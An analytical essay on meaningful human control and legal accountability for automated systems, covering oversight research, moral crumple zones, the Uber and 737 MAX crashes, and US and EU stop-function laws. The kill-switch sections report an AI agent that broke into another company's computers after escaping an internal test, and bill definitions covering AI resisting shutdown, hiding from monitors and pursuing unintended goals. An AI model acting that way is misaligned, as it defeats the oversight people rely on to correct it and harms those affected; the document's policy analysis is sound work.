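Diplomats and campaigners who wanted to restrict autonomous weapons settled on the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They say that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, and give the example of an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The operator affects what happens, but he doesn't control it in any sense that would justify blaming him.

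Their definition adapts a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it could respond to good reasons for acting otherwise, and if the process was the person's own. A man with severe agoraphobia who can't bring himself to go outside and help a stranger sees the reason to help, but his phobia blocks it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to the whole arrangement of people and machines:

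* **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts had been different, its behaviour would have been different too.
* **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person understands, or could understand, that others may rightly hold him or her to account for those effects.

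An image classifier shows how tracking can fail unnoticed. It seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies, but it was relying on snow in the background. A reviewer who sees only correct answers has no reason to intervene and no warning that the classifier will mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. The benefits software could fail in the same way if it treated an employer's late report as a sign of undeclared income. An override helps only if the caseworker can see that the software is doing this.

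Tracing resembles how people judge a drunk driver. He may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink earlier. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a pilot has a duty to check before take-off whether the cockpit systems will let him do his job, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. If the pilot couldn't have discovered the problem, responsibility passes to the designers.

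Sometimes nobody meets the tracing condition. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody then has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that the condition requires. The same could easily happen in an office where the software company knows how often its product errs but the caseworker's name is on the decision.

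Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people can disagree about whose reasons a system should track. One well-informed person is also enough to satisfy tracing, even if everyone else is ignorant. The account doesn't require a stop button, so a commander who plans an attack properly could keep meaningful control of a weapon that no one can recall. If the account is right, an override may help a person control a system, but holding it doesn't show that the person had control.

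### How well reviewers correct the machine

Governments have mostly assumed that reviewers can do what the rules expect of them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stress that officials keep discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without precisely defining it. Green compared these policies with research on how people use automated advice and concluded that people cannot reliably provide any of the three kinds of oversight.

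Some of that research found that people trust machines too much. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. Other studies found that people override too freely. American judges often reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and several studies found them harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same risk score. Reviewers seem to have trouble picking the right cases to override, so urging them to override more often could make things worse. More information doesn't reliably help either. In some of the experiments Green reviewed, explanations of the algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

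Green didn't pool the studies into a single estimate, and some of them tested laypeople on artificial tasks. He also cites a counterexample in which call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors in a risk score that helps them decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. They plausibly did better because they had information about the families besides the score. If so, the result helps show when an override works, but it doesn't support rules that fail to specify what information the reviewer can see.

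The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes several newer experiments. In one, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The team reported that the most experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The effects are very large for a small study, and they suggest that expertise reduces the influence of wrong suggestions but does not come close to eliminating it.

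In another experiment, 220 clinicians read descriptions of patients and chose antidepressants for them. Their choices got worse when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple, readable explanation. The European Commission's research centre tested 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received advice from a fair AI system and others from a biased one. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the biased advice, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

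This last finding raises a different issue from the mammograms. The EDPS lists four requirements for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions". A reviewer who understands that a recommendation is discriminatory but approves it to please her employer has much less of an excuse than one who lacks information, although oversight fails just as badly in both cases. So evidence that oversight fails doesn't always show that the overseer is blameless.

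A person can also have an override but lack the practical authority to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

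### An invented calculation

Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 decisions a year and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. A reviewer checks every decision and catches 40% of the errors, a little worse than the experienced radiologists did. She corrects 80 decisions, and 120 people still receive a wrong one.

Her work has value because it leaves 80 people better off. But the 120 remaining errors now carry her signature. Before she arrived, they were software errors, and a complaint about them would have led to whoever chose the software. Now the agency can truthfully say that an official reviewed every case, and it will name her when a claimant asks who is to blame.

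If she also wrongly overrides only 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, she adds 98 new errors, and the total rises to 218, which is more than the agency had without her. With a 40% catch rate, she reduces the number of wrong decisions only if she wrongly overrides fewer than about 0.8% of the correct ones. At three minutes a case, the review takes 500 hours, or about twelve and a half working weeks. The agency shouldn't expect the same results if it gives her half that time.

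### What a stop button lets a person do

The reviewer in this calculation can change an outcome, but someone with only a stop button can't. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) expresses this difference using computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. It treats the software as a program that pauses at certain points to consult a person. A consultation is a "real query" if the person's answer can change which outputs remain possible. The power to halt the program with no output doesn't make a consultation a real query.

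This gives three main arrangements. In "trivial monitoring" there are no real queries, so in each case the program either produces the result it would have produced anyway or produces nothing. In "endpoint action" there is one real query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. In "involved interaction" the program and the person exchange queries repeatedly. A route planner, for example, might offer the driver one route to accept or reject, several to choose from, or work out the journey with her step by step.

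Having only a stop button is trivial monitoring. The person who holds it can prevent a bad result but has no part in shaping it. If she fails to press it, she may be responsible for letting the result through, but other people are responsible for what the result was.

Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, because the program's questions reveal something of how it is reaching a decision. But they think this has an unavoidable drawback. When a person gives one approval at the end, everyone can see who approved, but the more often a person and a program exchange information, the harder it becomes to tell whose contribution caused the harm.

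A clear record of who approved a decision doesn't show whether that person could have known it was wrong. The arrangement that makes the approver easiest to identify may also give her the least understanding of what she is approving.

### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that observers focus their blame on the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues gave participants descriptions of crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. A person who holds an override is usually in this second situation, because the machine has erred and she has failed to correct it.

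Medical studies show that blame also depends on what the machine advised. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. If an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the blame.

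Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave American adults an account of a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed. Half of the participants sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed the bleed. The share was 73% when the AI system had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For a missed lung cancer, the shares were about 64% and 79%.

Participants in all these studies judged short written stories, without lawyers or expert witnesses, so real juries might behave differently. But the medical results suggest that a doctor who worries about being sued has a reason to agree with the machine, even though her review is supposed to guard against habitual agreement.

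### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human operator of an automated system can shield the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities", despite having had little control over it. The system, and the people who designed and managed it, then appear not to be at fault.

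Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and managers had put up with a faulty filter for weeks. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage treated their mistakes in isolation.

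She also describes how rules can produce this result. Under the US certification standards she cites, an autopilot counts as having worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the paperwork records a working machine and a human error, even if the real problem was the handover. US regulations also make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do.

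The pattern isn't universal. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and blame settled on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had revealed the cause before the press took up the story. She expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Her evidence is a handful of cases she chose, along with their headlines, which show how the pattern works but not how common it is.

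Green describes a case in which facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man. The police chief said the technology hadn't failed and blamed a horrible investigation. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it.

### Uber in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel, with the job of taking over if the software failed. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the last seconds from the report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents:

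| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 minutes | The car had been driving itself since about this point, and the driver had no tasks except to watch |
| 6 seconds | The driver was looking down |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected Herzberg, then misclassified her for about four seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | It first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 seconds | It warned the driver |
| 0.02 seconds | She took the wheel |

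Nobody can react usefully to 0.2 seconds of warning, but the warning was only a backup, and Uber expected the driver to watch the road. Police said that her phone had been streaming a television show, and calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped more than 40 feet short of Herzberg. The driver therefore had the skill and authority to stop the car, and would have had the time if she had been watching. She failed to stop it because she wasn't paying attention, which was partly her own fault.

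The driver's distraction was also predictable, because people watch badly when a machine does the work and rarely needs them. Uber had nevertheless reduced the crew from two people to one some months before the crash, and it had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

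Legal responsibility was divided differently. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on her. That is right about criminal liability but misleading about civil liability, because Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on secret terms within two weeks of the crash.

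Tempe is therefore only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. Blaming the driver was reasonable. Prosecuting only her is harder to justify, because the people who designed her job had good reason to expect that someone would eventually do it badly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Together they killed 346 people. Both planes carried MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically. In each case, faulty readings from a single sensor triggered it repeatedly.

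The pilots did have an override, two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor MCAS used. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew were fighting a system they had never heard of. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same plane and landed safely after using the switches. This shows that the override worked, but not that the next crew should have understood the problem in a few minutes of conflicting alarms. The EDPS attributes the crashes partly to overreliance on automation, which seems wrong for the Lion Air pilots because they didn't know the software existed.

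The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing had sent airlines instructions after the first crash. They used the switches but couldn't turn the manual wheel meant to replace the motor. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. US investigators later complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's own performance. Even so, knowing where the override was did not give the crew a workable way to save the plane.

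Some early commentary blamed the pilots, including remarks by a senior US congressman about foreign training. That explanation didn't last. The second crash made it implausible, regulators grounded the fleet, and investigators obtained Boeing's internal messages. The legal consequences fell mostly on the company:

| Party | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Boeing, criminal case | Agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, over a charge of conspiring to defraud the US aviation regulator. Prosecutors later found that it had breached the agreement. They made a new one worth $1.1 billion in 2025, and a judge dismissed the charge that November |
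| Boeing, civil claims | Accepted liability for compensation over the Ethiopian crash in 2021. In November 2025 a Chicago jury awarded one victim's family more than $28 million |
| Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX | Stood trial for fraud, accused of misleading the regulator about MCAS. A jury acquitted him in 2022 |
| Boeing's former chief executive | Paid $1 million in 2022 to settle a securities regulator's claim that he had misled investors, without admitting or denying it |

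The judge who dismissed the criminal charge against Boeing wrote that he disagreed with the prosecutors' decision but lacked the authority to block it. Many of the victims' families had opposed the deal because they wanted a public trial. Boeing paid far more than Uber's safety driver could have, but no jury heard the criminal case against the company.

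## What do laws that require a stop function hold people answerable for?

A law can require a company to be able to stop its system without making anyone answer for what the system did before it was stopped. Most laws about stop functions set out in detail who must be able to stop the system, who must decide to stop it, and what conduct is penalised, but not who owes anything to people already harmed.

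### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into another company's computers. The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others, spent computing power worth more than $100 million on developing it, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to keep the ability to:

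* stop the system from producing outputs
* cut off users' access
* suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
* shut the system down

The secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its work to an earlier version.

A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. One type is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The other three, which don't require any harm, are interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment by the system from whatever monitors it, and a "loss-of-control scenario" in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The secretary can order the company to do any of the four things on the list after determining that a covered incident has occurred.

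A company can owe up to $2 million for each day it violates the Act, and up to $20 million a day if it violates the part on emergency orders. Suppose one company's model unexpectedly does $150 million in damage. The company reports this on the fourteenth day, obeys a shutdown order at once and keeps the required records, so it owes no penalty. A second company's model has harmed nobody, but for 100 days the company fails to maintain any means of shutting it down. It could owe $200 million. The bill therefore makes companies answer for keeping a working switch and obeying orders about it. The gravity of a violation and the company's culpability affect the size of a penalty, but only once the company has broken one of these duties.

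The bill gives the people who lost the $150 million no new claim, but it takes none away, so they could still sue under state law. It might help them with evidence, because a company that receives an emergency order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its telemetry (the records of how it ran). This duty begins only with the order. If the company switched the model off on the first afternoon, before the secretary had acted, the bill would require a report but would not require the company to preserve anything. The bill also exempts from federal and state freedom-of-information laws the nonpublic information that companies submit. A court could still make the company hand over its documents in a lawsuit, but people deciding whether to sue would have less information.

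The bill provides for answerability beyond its penalties. The secretary may investigate, demand documents and take testimony under oath, and must offer a hearing before imposing a penalty. The department could serve as a forum under Bovens's definition of accountability, since it can question, judge and penalise the company. But the questions and penalties concern compliance with the Act, and the secretary does not have to ask any questions.

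The secretary must also report to Congress after each emergency order, giving the determination behind it, the actions ordered and the company's name. The report need not cover what the company knew beforehand or who was hurt, and the bill sets no deadline for it. Making the secretary explain each order is valuable, because a mistaken one could do great damage to a company and its customers, but the requirement does much less to make the company explain its own conduct.

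Some descriptions of the bill are broader than its text. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quoted a supporter who said the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill treats credible risk as a factor in the abilities that companies must keep, but the government can issue an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. The difference is smaller than it looks because a loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody has been hurt yet.

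The exclusion of testing is a bigger limitation. Nothing that happens during "red-teaming" (attacking a system deliberately to find its faults) or "other structured testing" counts as a covered incident. Lieu's office said the bill addresses the problems that the OpenAI breach caused. But the breach began inside an internal test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agent got out. Even then, the bill may not cover the breach, because it leaves "other structured testing" undefined and applies only to systems that a company makes available to others.

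Ordinary administrative harm is also far outside its scope. Even if the hypothetical benefits software had met the development-cost threshold, it would take about 28 years to do $100 million in damage by wrongly withholding 300,000 a month.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to introduce it again.

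### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on the same day. It covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It also contains a power to stop them:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop the system | The companies that offer it | No explicit duty to build a stop function, but developers must obey orders |
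| Who can order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| When | After a covered incident | When a model presents an imminent risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in certain kinds of incident |
| How long an order lasts | No fixed limit | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Penalty for defying it | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |
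| New claim against the developer for harmed people | None | None |

The Secretary of Commerce would have to explain much more than the Secretary of Homeland Security. A final order from Commerce would have to include its factual basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to publish it, with redactions where necessary. A developer could demand a hearing on the initial order, where the secretary would have to show that the evidence supports it. This process would also become the government's only lawful way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

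Other parts of the bill require developers to account for their own conduct. Large developers must publish safety plans and follow them, hire independent auditors each year, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in Lieu's bill. Each violation can cost up to $1 million per day. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident, with no general exception for tests, and some of the duties cover models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI would therefore have found it harder to argue that its breach fell outside this bill.

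The very largest developers must also hire a licensed organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. After each assessment, the developer has 14 days to tell the assessor how it will correct any problems, and the assessor then has seven days to judge whether those actions are enough. This exchange is closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than anything in the Kill Switch Act. However, it concerns how well the developer manages catastrophic risk, so it would do little for someone harmed in a smaller incident.

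The bill also limits harmed people's right to sue licensed assessors. If a model that an assessor examined causes a catastrophe, people can sue the assessor only over a death or serious injury, and only if they prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A family whose house burned down because an assessor had been careless would have no claim against it. Claims against the developer survive, because the bill preserves state laws of general application. It is reasonable to worry that nobody would take on the work if one mistake might lead to a billion-dollar claim, but insurance or a cap on damages would address that and still let the family sue the assessor. Trahan's office left the immunity out of its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill.

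Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. They also described a roadmap from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that calls for mandatory incident reporting, government authority to halt dangerous models, and liability rules. The group evidently didn't think that the power to halt a model would settle who pays for the damage.

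### The EU AI Act

The EU's Article 14 requires the developer to make oversight possible and the deployer to provide the overseers. In the European Commission's text, the overseer must be able to interrupt a high-risk system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The safe state matters because stopping a system can also do harm. A benefits program that halts halfway through the monthly payments might leave thousands of people without money, including many whose cases it had decided correctly.

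A stop button is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it, so Article 14 also requires the developer to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware that they may trust it too much. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The advisers in Polish employment offices would not have met that standard, because their managers discouraged them from changing results. These duties fall on the organisations, so a caseworker who fails to press the button is not personally liable for that under the Act.

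The deployer's duty to suspend a risky system goes further than a duty to stop it, because the deployer must also tell the authority, which can then ask about the problem. After a serious incident, the European Commission's text of Article 26 requires the deployer to notify the supplier and the authorities immediately. The agency must tell claimants that they are subject to a high-risk system, but the article doesn't require it to tell the 1,000 people who lost payments that it has suspended the system, or why.

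Developers and deployers that breach their duties under the Act can be fined up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined, so a benefits agency might pay nothing.

Harmed people can complain to the market surveillance authority. If a high-risk system's output has seriously affected someone, Article 86 also entitles them to an explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the decision. This right comes closest in the Act to making the deployer accountable to the person harmed, but it doesn't include compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over AI systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

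The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) noted a transitional rule that matters as much as this delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring program first sold in November 2027 might therefore never need a stop button. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design doesn't change.

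Article 93 already allows the Commission to request that a provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers, up to the same maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover, for refusing such a request, withholding documents or denying it access to evaluate the model. A company can therefore be penalised for refusing to give an account even if it stops the model promptly. None of the money goes to people the model has harmed.

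### Two sets of principles

Governments have also written non-binding principles for AI, and two of the best known list the ability to stop a system separately from accountability or responsibility. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The revised principle on "robustness, security and safety" calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. The next principle, on accountability, says that the organisations and individuals involved should be accountable for whether AI systems work properly and for following the other principles. It also says that these organisations and individuals should keep data, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries.

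The accountability principle includes the principle about overriding. An organisation can be held accountable for never building a way to stop its system. If it did build one and used it, it still has to account for how the system was working before it was stopped.

The US Defense Department adopted five AI principles in 2020. The "responsible" principle requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and care, and to remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The "governable" principle requires the department to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The advisory board's draft had mentioned "human or automated" disengagement. A drone that detects a fault and shuts itself down would satisfy that version without anyone deciding to stop it, but the officer who sent the drone would still have to explain why they sent it.

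Separate headings are only modest evidence that a stop function and responsibility are different things, because the Defense Department also lists "traceable" separately, and most people would count record-keeping as part of accountability. Still, if the drafters had thought a working stop function made somebody answerable, they would have had little need for another principle on who remains responsible.

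### Laws that begin with the harm

Other laws deal with responsibility directly and don't depend on whether anyone could stop the system. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants in civil lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI they developed, modified or used can't argue in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. As a column on Common Dreams explained, this doesn't make them automatically liable. They can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

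AB 316 therefore removes only part of Matthias's responsibility gap. The programmer of his self-steering Mars vehicle could no longer defend herself by saying only that the vehicle chose its own route into the hole. But she could still say that nobody could have foreseen that choice, which is the core of Matthias's argument. The law works best against a company that uses the system's autonomy to avoid discussing its own conduct. Without that excuse, the company has to discuss its testing, its warnings and the other parties involved.

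The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation without proving fault. They have to show that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. Software can become dangerous later, so under the new directive liability depends on whether the product is still within the "manufacturer's control". The manufacturer keeps control if it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. It is then liable for defects due to its software, including those caused by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

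Suppose a home heating controller works properly for two years, then begins to overheat the boiler. The manufacturer could fix it with an update over the internet but doesn't, and a house burns down. The owner can claim compensation for the house because the manufacturer could have updated the controller. If the manufacturer disables every other controller the next morning, it may save other houses, but it still has to pay for the one that burned down.

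The directive is the best legal support for the idea that power over a system brings accountability with it. It makes a manufacturer with continuing power over a product liable to the person harmed, even if the manufacturer never used that power. But this power is the ability to update the product, and the liability comes from the directive. A manufacturer with the same ability in a country without such a law might owe nothing.

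A stop requirement can also help an injured person indirectly. Under the directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, somebody injured by a high-risk machine could cite its missing stop button to invoke this presumption. Courts may also consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, though a recall doesn't create a presumption that it was. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.

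The directive would not help the 1,000 benefits claimants, however, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. They would have to use administrative or other national law to recover the 1,800 each lost.

### Naming a manager in advance

British financial regulators try to solve the problem of many hands before anything goes wrong. Since 2016 banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, and this requirement now covers most of the financial industry. When a firm breaks a rule, its regulator can penalise the manager responsible for the area where the breach happened if it can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach from "occurring or continuing".

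The word "continuing" makes stopping a breach part of the manager's duty, and "occurring" covers what the manager did before it began. A manager who shuts down a faulty lending program within an hour has a good defense against the charge of letting the breach continue, but she may still have to explain why she approved the program without testing it.

TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018, and many of them could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, also fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the platform's supplier was ready. The PRA did not have to work out first who had been in charge of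 the technology. The bank paid the redress, so naming a manager helped with explanation and punishment more than with repair.

### Knight Capital and the trading kill function

Share trading has both kinds of rule, and a trading failure in 2012 tested some of them. On 1 August, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began using new software in the system that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician had failed to copy the new program to one of eight servers. That server still held old code, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. Over 45 minutes the system carried out more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

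Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't set these messages up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the system while it was running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident. Someone needed to disconnect the system quickly, and Knight had not prepared anyone to make that decision.

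In 2013 Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case, about 2.6% of what it had lost. It was the first case under a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above set financial limits. The SEC faulted Knight for inadequate controls and for poor testing and review of its software. The rule also required the chief executive to certify the controls each year, and the SEC found the certification inadequate, but it charged no individual. Knight's shareholders lost much more than the settlement, because the $400 million rescue the firm needed within days left them with a small part of the company.

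Since January 2018, EU rules have required any firm that uses trading algorithms to have what Knight lacked, a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. The same article of the rules requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in constant contact with someone who does, as well as with the people responsible for each algorithm. The firm must also have clear lines of accountability for approving and updating its algorithms.

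In Britain, the PRA also expects banks to identify which senior manager is responsible for algorithmic trading. Firms must certify that staff who approve the use of a trading algorithm are fit for the job. If the same failure happened at such a bank, someone could stop the orders within seconds, and the regulator would know whom to question about the missing software on the eighth server.

Even then, the kill function would cancel only orders that had not yet been executed. Knight's 4 million trades had already gone through. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved most. Knight had to sell the remaining shares at a loss, and the traders who had profited from its mistake kept their gains.

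## When a regulator stops a system, does it also decide who was at fault?

A regulator that stops a system usually doesn't decide who was at fault. It can often stop the system on evidence of risk, or by agreement with the company, whereas a finding of fault takes longer and a court may overturn it. Of the eight cases below, California's suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise is the only one in which the authority gave specific alleged misconduct by the company as a reason for the stop and the company later admitted something similar.

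| Case | What the authority stopped | Fault found or admitted | Penalty | What harmed people received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, US, 2021 | Face-recognition models | Neither | None | Deletion of data, no money |
| WW/Kurbo, US, 2022 | Algorithms built on children's data | Neither; the companies settled | $1.5 million | Deletion of data, no money |
| Rite Aid, US, 2023 | Facial recognition in shops, for five years | Neither | None | Deletion of images, no money |
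| Cruise, California, 2023 | Driverless cars | Regulator alleged unsafe cars and misleading information; Cruise later admitted a false report | About $2.1 million, all for lack of candour | A private settlement |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Use of Italian users' data | Found in 2024 | €15 million, annulled in 2026 | No money |
| Replika, Italy, 2023 | Use of Italian users' data | Found in 2025 | €5 million | No money |
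| Grok, three Asian countries, 2026 | Public access | Not decided by the blocks | None from the blocks | Nothing from the blocks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | Access by foreign nationals | Neither | None | No known victims of the models; customers regained access |

### Deleting models at Everalbum and WW

Everalbum told users of its photo app, Ever, that it would apply face recognition only if they chose it. According to the FTC, it switched the feature on for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those photos and its face-recognition models. JD Supra noted that Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

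The app had already closed. JOLT Digest reported that the company had used the photos to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. Closing the app therefore left the company with that technology, and only the deletion order required the company to give it up. The order may have done the company little harm, since Paravision said it had already released a newer model that didn't use the app's photos.

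The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties under children's privacy law. In 2022 it used that law against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, alleging that they had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without their parents' permission (FTC, 2022). Hundreds of users who had signed up as teenagers later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13, and kept their access until FTC staff contacted the companies.

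WW and Kurbo agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million, about 0.1% of WW's 2021 revenue. The government collected the money for what the Department of Justice's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc* called "alleged violations", and none of it went to the families.

### Remedy, deterrent or punishment

In a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the settlement made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Lawyers call this disgorgement, which means taking away a wrongful gain. Chopra evidently didn't regard deletion as a penalty, because in the same statement he called it unfortunate that Everalbum would pay no penalty.

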